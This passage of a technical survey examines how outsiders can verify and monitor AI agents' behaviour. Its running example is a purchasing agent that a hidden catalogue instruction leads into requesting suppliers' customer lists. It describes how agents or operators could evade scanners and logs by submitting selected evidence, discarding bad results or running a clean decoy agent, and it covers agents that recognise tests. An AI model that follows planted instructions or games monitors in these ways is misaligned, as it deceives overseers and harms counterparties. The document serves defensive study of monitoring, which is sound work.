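One can read this as a sampling argument. If a substitute model's output differs detectably on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs, it passes $n$ independent replays with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Setting this probability to $\alpha$, the risk of error the verifier accepts, gives the largest $\epsilon$ that $n$ clean replays cannot rule out. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this limit is 26% of inputs after ten clean replays and about 3% after a hundred.

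Zhou's system detected seven attack scenarios in real time, with no false positives, in a full test with real model calls and pipelines of 5 to 20 agents. It added less than 0.02% to the running time. These results are encouraging for detecting swapped models and altered records. For attacks on an agent's behaviour at runtime, Zhou instead traced the attacks after the fact in a published set of recorded attacks.

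That difference arises because replay can show that the named model produced an action, but not that the action was acceptable. Suppose the hidden line in the parts catalogue is among the purchasing agent's recorded inputs. When the verifier feeds the same line to the same model, the model produces the same request for the customer list. The replay matches, so the check passes despite the agent's misconduct. Replay does detect tampering after the model has finished, for example when someone adds a phishing link to a harmless answer.

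The bound also assumes that the checked interactions are a fair sample. A hundred clean replays mean little if the manufacturer chose the hundred.

### Receipts from earlier counterparties

Companies that have dealt with the purchasing agent before have seen some of its conduct, and each could sign a receipt describing what the agent asked for and what it got. The manufacturer can't write these receipts alone, so they are a useful check on its logs. Zhou's ledger uses signatures from both sides of an interaction for this purpose. When one company's agent delegates work to another's, *AI Identity* requires both companies to keep records that an auditor can match. *CATP* (2026), a work on authorising local agents, cites *Notarized Agents*, a design for confidential receipts attested by the receiver.

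If the purchasing agent presents its own receipts, it will present only the good ones. If it asked for a supplier's customer list, the supplier might refuse and sign a receipt recording the request, but the agent would have no reason to show that receipt to anyone. Dishonest operators could also set up their own companies to issue favourable receipts.

Each counterparty sees only its own dealings with the agent. One request for a customer list could be a misunderstanding. Eleven requests to eleven suppliers look like a campaign, but each supplier has a receipt for only one of them. To see the pattern, someone other than the agent has to collect the receipts.

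### Probes chosen by a tester

A tester can question the agent directly instead of waiting for it to act or relying on records the operator chose. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an agent keeps to the abilities it has declared. Agents that use the A2A protocol publish an agent card listing their skills so that other agents can find them. AgentTrust reads the card and generates three kinds of question.

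If a weather agent declares that it can look up current conditions, a request for the weather in Paris is in scope and a request to schedule a meeting is out of scope. A question about how much snow Boston had last winter is a near-miss, because it is about weather but needs historical data. Red Hat finds that violations cluster around near-misses, but gives no counts.

AgentTrust then examines both what the agent wrote and what it did. A second language model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance. Separately, AgentTrust retrieves a trace of the tools that the agent called while answering. It builds a baseline from the tools the agent actually uses for in-scope questions, and the judge checks whether each of those tools fits a declared skill. The trace can then lower the score for the text:

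- If the trace contains no violation, the text score stands.
- If the agent used a declared tool on a question it should have refused, the score for that answer falls by half.
- If the agent used an undeclared tool, or answered from memory when it should have looked something up, the score for that answer is zero.

A much harsher rule sets the agent's whole trust score to zero if it makes a single undeclared tool call in any probe. Suppose an agent answers twenty probes and the text of every answer earns 1.0, but the trace shows that it called an undeclared tool before politely refusing one request. Zeroing only that answer would give an average of 0.95, but AgentTrust gives the agent 0. Red Hat argues that once an agent has used tools it never declared, none of its other scores can be trusted. The text of the refusal earned 1.0 despite the undeclared call, so the other nineteen answers might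 also have problems that their text doesn't show.

This seems right for a check before admission, where an undeclared route to data can matter more than any number of good answers. It will also penalise an honest developer who forgot to list a tool. Red Hat excludes tool failures from the score because they reflect a server's reliability rather than the agent's conduct, but it makes no such allowance for a carelessly written agent card.

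A supplier would have difficulty getting the traces, because AgentTrust can read them only with access to the agent's internals. Without that access, it assesses only the text, and the polite refusal gets full marks. A supplier that tests a stranger's agent from outside would therefore miss the violation that Red Hat designed the rule to catch. The manufacturer could supply the traces, but these are again the operator's own records.

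Red Hat acknowledges other limits. AgentTrust tests single exchanges, not long conversations. Its judge may share blind spots with the agent it rates, and an attacker could write answers designed to score well with the judge. An agent with dozens of tools may not use every legitimate one during the in-scope questions, which would leave the baseline incomplete. Probes prevent the agent from choosing its evidence, but they show how it behaves under test rather than in real use. Some agents may also recognise that they are being tested, which a later section discusses.

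### A scanner that sees only what the agent sends

Pelto's protocol, NBTP, assigns measurement to independent services called oracle scanners. Nobody may run both an agent and the scanner that measures it, and each scanner must publish its method. Every 300 seconds, one scanner sends a test text to all the others, and the network excludes any scanner whose result differs from the majority by more than 0.05 until someone has reviewed it. These are sensible rules against a corrupt or faulty scanner.

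In a scan, the agent sends the scanner a piece of text of 1 to 100,000 characters, with a label for the setting it came from and proof that the agent has done a small computation. After a short exchange to show that the request is fresh, the scanner measures the text and returns three signed numbers for drift in coherence, density of hallucinations and friction with alignment. Pelto leaves the method of calculating them to each scanner. The agent then adds its own signature and broadcasts the result to other agents.

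So the agent chooses what the scanner measures. The purchasing agent can submit its 89 ordinary enquiries and leave out the 11 requests for customer lists, and every scanner will report good behaviour, even if it works correctly. Using a scanner that is independent of the agent's operator doesn't solve this, because the scanner can still depend on the agent for its evidence. Furno and Loia (2026), in the journal *Information*, make the related point that a signature proves who sent an assessment, not that the assessment is true.

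After a scan, the agent can also choose whether to broadcast the result, because it receives the result first and is responsible for broadcasting it. Each scanner accepts one request per agent every 60 seconds, but by default an attestation counts as missing only after 300 seconds. An agent could therefore get five results from one scanner, broadcast the best and discard the rest without being penalised for a missing attestation. The attestation contains a timestamp but no running count of scans, so other agents would not notice the four discarded results.

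Pelto addresses a related attack, "trust laundering", in which an agent keeps its trust current by having meaningless text scanned. The main defence is a small computation required for each request, about a million hash operations, which takes an ordinary computer 50 to 200 milliseconds. This slows bulk requests, but an agent that sends one carefully chosen text a minute would use at most a third of one per cent of its computing time on it.

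The other defences have the same limitation because they target fake activity, whereas the selection problem arises from real activity that someone has filtered. Scanners reject text whose entropy, a measure of how varied its characters are, falls below 2.5 bits per character. Repeated letters fail this test, but any text that uses just six characters equally often passes, since $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$. Scanners may also check whether the text fits the setting the agent named, and flag scores that stay implausibly steady. A purchasing agent's real price enquiries would pass both checks, because they fit its setting and vary naturally.

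Pelto's privacy advice is that agents should submit only the minimum needed for the measurement, because the scanner's operator can read whatever it receives. This makes it legitimate to filter the evidence, which is reasonable for a company with trade secrets but also gives a dishonest company an excuse for every gap in what it submits.

### Taking the choice away from the agent

The most direct way to address the selection problem is to keep a complete log. If the agent can reach the outside only through the gateway inside the protected hardware, the agent can't choose what to record. As with Ethane, this works only if the manufacturer blocks every other route, and an attestation of the gateway doesn't prove to the supplier that the manufacturer has done so.

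Counters can expose gaps in what the verifier receives. If the recorder numbers every action from 1 to 100 and the manufacturer hands over 89 entries, the verifier can ask for the missing eleven. The count of tool calls in a TRACE record works similarly within that record. But the published example has no number linking one record to the next, so an operator might withhold a whole record unless the public register reveals it. NBTP also numbers the short signals that agents broadcast to show they are running. These numbers must always increase, which stops anyone from replaying an old signal. But they count signals, not actions, so they can't reveal a missing enquiry.

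Reading every entry may be too expensive, or may disclose too much. The verifier can then choose a sample, provided the steps come in the right order:

1. The recorder numbers all its entries and sends the verifier a single hash that fixes the whole log.
2. The verifier picks entry numbers at random.
3. The manufacturer hands over those entries, with enough hashes to prove that they belong to the log it committed to.
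4. The verifier treats a missing entry as a failure.

If the manufacturer knew the numbers before it fixed the log, it could clean up those entries. With $n$ entries, $b$ of them bad, and a random sample of $k$, the chance that the sample contains no bad entry is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \binom{n-b}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For the purchasing agent, with 100 actions of which eleven are bad, the probability that a sample of 20 misses every bad action is about 0.07. The verifier would therefore catch the agent 93% of the time, whereas a manufacturer that picked the 20 entries itself would never be caught. Sampling is much weaker against rare misconduct. If only one of the 100 actions is bad, a sample of 20 misses it 80% of the time, which is too often when that action is the theft of a customer list.

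A verifier can use receipts from counterparties to test whether the log was complete in the first place. If an earlier supplier holds a receipt for a request on Tuesday and the manufacturer's numbered log has no entry for it, either the recorder missed the request or someone removed the entry. The verifier has to get the receipt directly from the supplier, for the reason given above.

These replies work best together, but each covers only the agent whose key is on the record. The manufacturer could again run a well-behaved agent alongside a badly behaved one and present only the good agent's log, which would be complete, correctly numbered and open to any sample the verifier chose.

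## How a trusted profile is defined

Even a complete and accurate log is of little use to a verifier without a trusted profile to compare it with. Suppose the log shows that the purchasing agent placed 24 of its 40 orders this week at night, although it had always ordered during the day. The log also shows that the agent emailed one supplier's price list to an address outside the manufacturer's approved contacts. The kind of profile the verifier uses determines whether it reports either change.

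Declared limits set out what the agent may do, such as the tools, data and addresses it may use. A learned baseline describes what the agent has usually done. A peer norm describes what similar agents usually do.

### Declared limits

A detailed example comes from high-performance computing, where many users share one cluster of machines. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, describe AEGIS, a system that monitors AI agents on such a cluster. They worry about an agent that follows a planted instruction while it still holds all its user's permissions. A user who works on three projects typically gives the agent access to the data of all three, even if its task concerns only one. AEGIS therefore gives each agent a constraint profile with limits in five dimensions. The last column shows how they apply to the purchasing agent.

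| Dimension | Limits on the cluster | A limit for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Which files the agent may read or change, and how much data | Prices and stock levels only |
| Network | Which endpoints it may contact, and how much it may send | Approved supplier addresses only |
| Tool invocation | Allowed and denied tools | Email and ordering, but no file sharing |
| Execution | Running time, memory and machines | Sessions of up to one hour |
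| Data flow | Boundaries between projects and between agents | One supplier's prices never go to another |

A user can write these limits by hand in YAML, a plain-text configuration format, or start from a template for a common job such as data analysis. AEGIS can also use a language model to generate the limits from the task description. AEGIS then signs the profile and links it to the job number that Slurm, the cluster's scheduler, assigned to the running agent, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive profile. This works because one institution starts the job, monitors it and runs the verifier. The manufacturer and the supplier share no scheduler, so they need another way to tie a profile to the connecting agent.

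On a real machine, AEGIS detected all four types of attack that Li and colleagues had implemented, in all three trials of each. Detection took about half a second, mostly because AEGIS reports once a second and the attacks began halfway through an interval. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes.

In a separate controlled study, detection depended on what the profile contained. When Li and colleagues removed the volume limits, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks, and with a profile that covered only file paths, it detected none. AEGIS also missed an attack through a compromised tool unless it searched for known injection patterns, an optional feature that is off by default. It raised no alerts on 42 legitimate actions, but a sample this small is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 7%.

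Li and colleagues did not measure how accurate the generated profiles are, and they still want a person to review them where the stakes are high. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) gives a reason for this caution. When a language model was given 372 access requirements directly, it produced a fully correct policy for fewer than one in six. When it failed, it usually produced no usable policy at all. An operator would notice that, but missing prohibitions are harder to notice because the policy still runs and allows too much. The model wrote complete rules denying access for three of the eight policies that needed them, while a pipeline that broke the work into steps did so for seven.

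Results for narrower tasks are better. *SkillScope* (2026) judges whether a single action exceeds what a task requires, with 93.5% precision and 93.1% recall, so it misses about seven in a hundred excessive actions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that permissions can now be set separately for each task, because an agent's task arrives as text that software can read. Withholding credentials that a task doesn't require removes the need to detect their misuse.

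**Declared limits can miss harm done through permitted actions.** *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) divides rules about an agent's actions into four classes, which are easiest to understand with examples from purchasing:

- Action-local rules concern a single call: "email only approved addresses".
- Relational rules depend on earlier events: "pay only suppliers that have sent a quote".
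- Metric rules add a time limit: "order within 24 hours of approval".
- Content-semantic rules depend on what a text means: "do not ask suppliers about their other customers".

Software can check recipients, earlier events and times in a structured log, but these checks can't assess what an email means. In the earlier example, all eleven requests for customer lists pass because the purchasing agent is allowed to use email, the suppliers' addresses are approved and the messages are short. Likewise, an agent allowed to place orders of up to €50,000 could place ten orders of €49,000 for parts the factory doesn't need. A cap on total spending would limit the loss, but it would not identify the first unnecessary order.

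### A baseline learned from the agent's past

A learned baseline needs no list of rules. Huang and colleagues propose a behavioural fingerprint with four parts:

$$BF_i = \langle \text{decision patterns},\ \text{interaction style},\ \text{resource usage},\ \text{temporal patterns} \rangle$$

Here $BF_i$ is the fingerprint of agent $i$. Its parts cover how the agent approaches problems, how it communicates, which computing resources and outside services it uses, and when it acts. The system then measures how far current behaviour is from the stored fingerprint:

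$$\text{Deviation}_i(t) = \lVert BF_i(t) - BF_i^{\text{baseline}} \rVert$$

$BF_i(t)$ is the fingerprint at time $t$, and $BF_i^{\text{baseline}}$ is the established fingerprint. The double bars stand for a norm, which combines the differences in all the features into one distance. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system requires further proof of identity, such as a signature made with the agent's private key. An agent that is following a planted instruction would still pass this check.

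Huang and colleagues do not specify the norm, the threshold or how to turn something like "decision patterns" into numbers. They also don't say how to scale the features, which can change the result completely. Suppose the purchasing agent's share of night orders rises from 0 to 0.6, while the data it sends per session rises from 400 to 430 kilobytes. With the ordinary straight-line distance, the deviation is

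$$\sqrt{0.6^2 + 30^2} \approx 30.0$$

and almost all of it comes from the data. In megabytes, the second difference is only 0.03, so the deviation is about 0.6 and almost all of it comes from the night orders. The agent's behaviour is the same in both calculations.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing new versions of an agent, uses a distance that avoids this problem. It reduces the records of an agent's runs to 14 numbers and compares versions by

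$$\Delta_M^2 = (\mu_b - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_b - \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_b$ and $\mu_c$ are the average fingerprints of the baseline and the candidate version, and $\Sigma$ records how much the features normally vary, alone and together. With a single feature, this is the difference divided by the standard deviation, squared. If the data per session normally varies by 60 kilobytes, a rise of 30 is half a standard deviation in any unit.

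The baseline also has to allow for ordinary variation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which question-answering agents averaged 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions over ten runs of the same task. This may not carry over to agents with more complex tools, according to the paper.

The supplier can measure only part of such a fingerprint itself. It can see when requests arrive and how the agent words them. *FP-Agent* (2026) shows that differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement, which a website can observe, reliably separated seven browsing agents from people and from one another. But the supplier sees only its own dealings with the agent, and at first contact there are none. It also can't see the agent's resource use, which takes place on machines that the manufacturer or its cloud provider controls.

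Decision patterns are even harder to profile. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) sorts an agent's steps into four types. Fixed rules can recognise three of them from tool calls, but they can't reliably identify planning. The model labels its own planning steps instead, so that part of the record is self-reported.

A verifier with enough access can generate its own measurements. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), the verifier gives a coding agent six test runs and compares its behaviour with profiles of known models. The verifier can answer "unknown" instead of forcing a match. However, the method uses records from the machine where the agent works, and a supplier would rarely have these for a stranger's agent.

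### Checking behaviour against the registered configuration

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, combine a registered configuration with measured behaviour. The operator registers a hash of the agent's model, its version and, in their main example, a target response time on a blockchain. A coherence policy $\pi$ then compares the registration with later behaviour:

$$\pi\big(\Phi_{Alg}(x),\ \Phi_{Beh}(x, W)\big) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

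$\Phi_{Alg}(x)$ is the registered configuration of agent $x$, and $\Phi_{Beh}(x, W)$ is its measured behaviour over a period $W$, such as 30 days. In the version Ramil and colleagues work out, the policy returns false if any monitored attribute $a$ differs from its baseline by more than a tolerance $\tau_a$.

The paper's example is a trading bot with a target response time of 200 milliseconds. Its past response times average 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, so a tolerance of three standard deviations is 45 milliseconds. This month's measured value is 280, which exceeds the target by more than the tolerance, so the bot's owner receives an alert. The choice of tolerance matters a good deal, because an earlier example in the paper treats 220 milliseconds as a warning sign, but a tolerance of 45 would allow it.

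The policy is meant to detect a swapped model. Since the operator doesn't disclose the model's weights again after registration, outsiders can't recheck the hash and have to look for indirect signs. Ramil and colleagues prove that the policy detects any swap that moves at least one monitored attribute beyond its tolerance, but this comes close to restating the rule. They acknowledge that how many real swaps cause such a change is an open question, and they report no experiments that would answer it.

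A model hash doesn't determine a response time or a refusal rate, so someone has to add the expected values to the profile, either by declaring a target or by using past measurements. In the trading example, the target and the past average are both 200 milliseconds, so the choice doesn't affect the result. If the bot had always averaged 230 milliseconds and now measured 260, it would fail against the target but pass against its own history.

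Response time is also a poor guide to conduct. A busy server slows an honest agent, and the purchasing agent can ask for a customer list as quickly as for a price. Ramil and colleagues list attributes that are more relevant, including records of decisions and a profile of the agent's tasks, but do not work out how to compare them.

### Norms drawn from similar agents

Comparing an agent with others that do the same job can reveal misconduct that is normal for that agent. If purchasing agents almost never ask for customer lists, one that does so in eleven of a hundred actions stands out, even if it has always done so at that rate.

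A difference from peers is weak evidence by itself. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating security alerts, compares a suspicious item with the most similar one on record and with harmless items of the same type. Its instructions are to treat a mismatch as an anomaly only if the behaviour itself looks anomalous. The same caution makes sense in purchasing, where an agent that buys steel for a shipyard will act differently from one that buys office paper.

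The closest possible peer is a trusted copy of the same software. *ProbeID* (2026) sends test inputs to a tool and measures how far its answers are from those of a reference version. A malicious copy that matches the reference on every test has a distance of zero, even if it does harm on other inputs. An agent vendor could compare a customer's agent with the vendor's own copy, but this would also miss harmful behaviour on untested inputs.

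Peers can also share a fault. If forty manufacturers use agents from one vendor whose standard prompt tells the agents to collect customer lists, the norm will include that behaviour. To establish the norm, someone would also have to gather records from companies that may compete with one another. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) treats an industry profile as a possible starting point that can't replace the current user's own requirements, which seems about right.

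### The purchasing agent under each profile

The three kinds of profile can disagree about the same conduct:

| What the agent does | Declared limits | Its own baseline | Peer norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts ordering at night for a new factory in another time zone | Pass, unless they restrict hours | Flag | Pass, if similar agents order at night |
| Sends a price list to an unlisted address for the first time | Flag | Flag, if the baseline includes recipients | Flag, if similar agents don't do this |
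| Has sent price lists to that address since its first day | Flag | Pass | Flag, if similar agents don't do this |
| Starts asking approved suppliers for customer lists | Pass | Flag, if the baseline includes what it asks for | Flag, if similar agents don't do this |

Ranking these cases by deviation from a baseline can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a fingerprint has two features, the share of orders placed at night and the number of price lists sent to unlisted addresses each week. The agent with the new factory moves from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0), a deviation of 0.6. An agent that has leaked five price lists a week since its first day stays at (0, 5), a deviation of zero, so any threshold low enough to flag it would flag every agent.

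A flag from the baseline also doesn't show what caused the behaviour. *TraceAegis* (2025) traces abnormal behaviour to two main sources, user instructions and tool responses. The night orders could have come from the factory manager or from a line hidden in a supplier's catalogue, and the verifier has to read the log to find out which.

A sensible profile would use declared limits for firm prohibitions, such as a ban on sending price lists to strangers, and flag unusual behaviour for investigation. The threshold for flagging behaviour is a statistical question.

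### Updating the profile and approving a new baseline

Suppose the company that provides the purchasing agent's model releases a new version overnight. The old baseline now describes a model that no longer runs. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that ordinary change control can miss the change, because the agent's operator changed nothing. The verifier may then raise false alarms or, worse, give false assurance. The paper requires the operator to suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and the recent behaviour data, and run a new validation that produces a new baseline. The agent returns only if it passes, and agents in the first two risk tiers get no exceptions.

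*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) takes a less sweeping approach, in which an update requires a review of only the evidence it affects. Test tasks and scoring rules may still be valid, but claims about the agent's output need new evidence if the tested system has changed materially. If the purchasing agent gets a new model, the ban on unlisted addresses can stay in place, but the baseline must be learned again. A prompt update that gives the agent a new job, such as arranging transport, may require new limits as well.

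A profile can include the conditions that would invalidate it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes an expiry date and a machine-readable list of invalidating changes. These include more consequential types of action, the removal of an important safeguard, new access, and any change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour.

Before adopting an update, the operator can run old and new versions on the same requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends grouping the tests by risk, running each several times and setting the limits of acceptable change beforehand. *RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of the difference:

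$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request drawn from the range of requests $\mathcal{D}$, and $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses, such as answering, referring the matter to a person or authorising an action. If 15 of 500 saved requests lead to a different type of outcome, $D$ is 0.03, and a reviewer should inspect those 15. Some of the changes may be improvements. The measure misses changes within a type, so an agent that starts ordering the wrong pump housing instead of the right one counts as unchanged.

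Someone then has to approve the new profile, and the agent should not be able to do this. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* requires an explicit, authorised revision and a preserved history whenever the meaning of a requirement changes. Fitting observed preferences better is not enough to authorise a new standard. By the same reasoning, a verifier should not accept eleven requests for customer lists as normal just because they now appear in the data.

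Choosing who approves a profile is harder between companies. If the manufacturer alone can approve it, it can announce an update after a week of misconduct by its agent and include that misconduct in the new profile. If every supplier has to approve, a manufacturer with 200 suppliers needs 200 approvals for each change to a prompt. A workable compromise would let the manufacturer propose the profile and an independent verifier approve it, with the old version kept on file. The attestation could then state the profile's version, approver and date, so that a supplier can see, for example, that the profile is one day old and decide whether that is acceptable.

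The new baseline also needs data. Letting the updated agent work for a few weeks is the easiest way to collect them, but the agent can place binding orders during that time. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* objects to finding out whether a high-stakes system is safe by letting it cause real consequences. The manufacturer could instead collect the first data in a test environment, or the supplier could let the agent ask for quotes but not place orders until the verifier approves a baseline.

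## Detecting departures from the profile

A verifier with an approved profile still has to decide how much unusual behaviour should raise an alarm. If it waits for more evidence, it raises fewer false alarms but detects real misconduct later. For example, a single unusual tool call may be chance and thirty in a week probably aren't, but by then the purchasing agent could have collected thirty customer lists.

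### Adding up weak evidence

Statisticians have studied this trade-off for decades under the name of change detection. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, applies it to deployed language models. A monitor reduces each interaction to a score, updates a running statistic, and raises an alarm the first time the statistic crosses a threshold. The classic statistic is the cumulative sum, which goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page:

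$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest observation, $f_0(x_t)$ is its probability under normal behaviour, and $f_1(x_t)$ is its probability after a change. The logarithm is positive when the observation fits the changed behaviour better. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose 1% of the purchasing agent's tool calls normally go to undeclared tools, and the verifier wants to detect a rise to 10%. Each undeclared call adds $\ln(0.10/0.01) \approx 2.30$ to the sum, and every other call subtracts $0.095$, because $\ln(0.90/0.99) \approx -0.095$. After the change, the average call adds

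$$0.10 \times 2.30 - 0.90 \times 0.095 \approx 0.144$$

With $h = 5$, the alarm comes after about 35 calls on average. From a starting value of zero, three undeclared calls trigger the alarm if at most 20 ordinary calls come between the first and the last.

If the agent's behaviour never changes, the same rule raises a false alarm about once every 5,000 calls. Raising $h$ by another 2.30 would make false alarms roughly ten times rarer and add about 16 calls to the delay.

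The floor at zero prevents an agent's normal calls from offsetting later abnormal ones. Without it, 1,000 normal calls would take the sum to about −71. An agent that then followed a planted instruction could make nearly 500 calls before the sum got back to zero.

The verifier has to guess the changed rate in advance, and a wrong guess can delay the alarm. If the rate rises to only 5%, the rule above takes roughly 100 calls to raise an alarm, and at 3% it takes nearly 300. A single undeclared call adds only 2.30, which is too little to raise an alarm, so firm limits have to cover acts that would be disastrous even once.

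These calculations assume that calls are independent, but an agent's calls rarely are. Xie points out that each interaction depends on earlier ones, through the conversation, the tools and the user's reactions. One innocent task might need the same undeclared tool five times in a row, which would set off the alarm. Xie recommends looking for a change in how the score behaves given the earlier interactions.

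The verifier also has to choose what to score. In the running example, the purchasing agent used email, a tool it had declared, to ask for customer lists, so a sum that counts undeclared calls would stay near zero. Most research on agents therefore concerns how to turn a record of conduct into a useful score, which is the step before the sum.

### Detectors that examine a whole task

Researchers usually report recall, the share of bad cases that a detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines the two into one number, which is high only if both are high.

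The detector in *TraceAegis* learns from normal runs. It collects an agent's tool calls at a gateway and splits them into short sequences that recur across tasks. A language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence normally occurs. To pass, a new run must consist of familiar sequences and meet their conditions. For example, a clinic's agent may send a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The tool calls come in a familiar order, but the symptom doesn't match the department, so the run fails the check.

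The test used two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that submits purchase requests for a car maker. Each had 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar sequence, and half followed a familiar sequence with something wrong in it. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the detector reached 96.3% recall and 96.7% precision on the clinic agent, and about 93% for both on the purchasing agent. DeepSeek-V3 alone had similar precision but caught only 78% and 76% of the abnormal runs. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the detector's recall on the purchasing agent fell to 71%.

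In a trial at a technology company, the detector caught 132 of 140 attacks that a security team built to disrupt the order of an agent's steps. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the verification step. No single call looked malicious, so only the order of the calls revealed the attack. The detection figure does not measure how often normal work sets off an alarm, which the company would also need to know.

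He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, examine agents that drift from the task their user authorised while every step remains plausible. They first tested nine measures that rate single steps, the best of which reached an AUROC of 73%. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50%. The AUROC rose to between 97% and 99% when they scored the same runs on whether the agent stays within its role, pursues the user's goal, and has evidence for what it does.

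Their monitor turns this into a running score. At each step, a language model fills in a fixed form about the latest action. Fixed formulas convert the form into three deviations between 0 and 1, for role ($R_t$), goal ($G_t$) and evidence ($E_t$). The monitor combines them into a score for the step, $D_t$, and adds that score to a running total, $T_t$:

$$D_t = w_1 R_t + w_2 G_t + w_3 E_t + 0.25\,J_t$$

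$$T_t = D_t + k\,T_{t-1}$$

The three weights $w$ add up to 1. The term $J_t$ is zero unless all three deviations exceed 0.40, so it gives extra weight to moderate deviations that occur together. The factor $k$ sets how much of the earlier total carries over. As with the cumulative sum, several small deviations can together trigger an alarm.

He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 runs of desktop, financial and clinical tasks. With the two larger of three language models, its F1 for drift exceeded 93% in every field, and at least 95.8% of normal runs passed without an alarm. It was much worse at detecting agents that kept working after finishing the task, or that relied on weak evidence while appearing careful. The median F1 for these behaviours was 18%, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. The monitor detected them well in desktop tasks, where a finished task usually leaves a visible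 trace, and poorly in tasks where the agent mainly reads and reasons. He and colleagues conclude that changing the threshold can't make up for evidence missing from the environment. The runs averaged 7.9 steps, which is short for a study of long tasks, so little can be learned from them about an agent that works for weeks.

An alarm from either detector doesn't identify the cause. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five items from its memory, including a harmless one that looks suspicious and a routine-looking one that contains an attacker's payment address. Neutralising each item in turn and replaying the rest of the task can reveal the harmful one, but this requires five extra replays at every such step. Pan and colleagues propose doing these replays offline and using the results to train a faster model that estimates each item's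 risk during live work. For the purchasing agent, such a method might trace the requests for customer lists to the line in the parts catalogue.

### Comparing recent behaviour with a baseline

A monitor can compare a recent block of behaviour with an earlier one instead of keeping a running total. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the servers that provide an agent's tools. It records a server's first calls as a baseline, then uses a language model at regular intervals to compare the latest calls with that baseline and judge whether the server has drifted. Before this stage, the system sends the server mock requests and runs its tools in isolation.

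The comparison helped against only one kind of attack, in which a server behaves well at first and later turns malicious. It raised the detection rate for that attack by 1 to 27 percentage points, depending on the language model. It added nothing in the other five sets of attacks, because nearly everything the system caught had already failed an earlier stage.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their system preserves normal use, but its false-alarm rate differed between language models. Over five runs, it wrongly flagged an average of 2.4% of harmless servers with GPT-4o-mini and 29.4% with Qwen3-235B. Because a language model makes the judgement, a verifier cannot calculate the false-alarm rate in advance, although it could for a cumulative sum with known rates. It would have to measure the rate for its own model if it adapted the method to an agent's conduct, which Zhou and colleagues did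 not test.

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, gives a detector three possible outputs instead of two. The system is for coding agents, and it scores the user's prompts, not the agent's actions. It compares each prompt with a set of sentences that describe good practice and another set that describes known mistakes. The drift score is the average similarity to the three closest good sentences minus the average similarity to the three closest bad ones:

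| Output | Condition |
|---|---|
| Aligned | Score above 0.05 |
| Deviation | Score below −0.032, or a similarity of at least 0.538 to any single bad sentence |
| Neutral | Anything else |

The neutral band makes sense for behavioural attestation because a verifier often has too little evidence for a verdict either way. The accuracy figures are less convincing. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.92 over several revisions, but the last revision added examples based on prompts that the detector had misjudged in the same test. Wang acknowledges this and treats 0.92 as an illustration. In the abstract, Wang also claims 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but the section on that test says only that the results will come later.

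Wang also found that system notifications caused an estimated 80% of false alerts in real sessions, because they arrive through the same channel as the user's prompts. A filter removed them. A verifier that reads an agent's logs could easily have the same problem.

### Why most alarms can be false

All of these results come from tests with a large share of bad cases. In real use, hijacked agents, which follow instructions planted by an outsider, may be rare. A larger share of alarms would then be false, even if the detector worked as well as it did in the tests.

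Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to the supplier comes from a hijacked agent. The detector catches 95% of hijacked agents and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 come from hijacked agents, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 healthy agents. Only 95 of 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9%. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

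where $\pi$ is the share of hijacked agents, TPR is the share of them that the detector catches, and FPR is the share of healthy agents that it wrongly flags. For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%.

A pass is more informative. Of the 98,906 agents that the detector doesn't flag, five are hijacked, so a pass lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. To achieve this, the supplier has to question or refuse about 1% of its honest callers.

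A second check on every flagged agent would help if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, about 90% of double alarms would then be correct, and the two checks together would still catch 90% of hijacked agents. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. For example, if the manufacturer opens a factory in another time zone, its night orders may trigger false alarms in both checks for the same reason.

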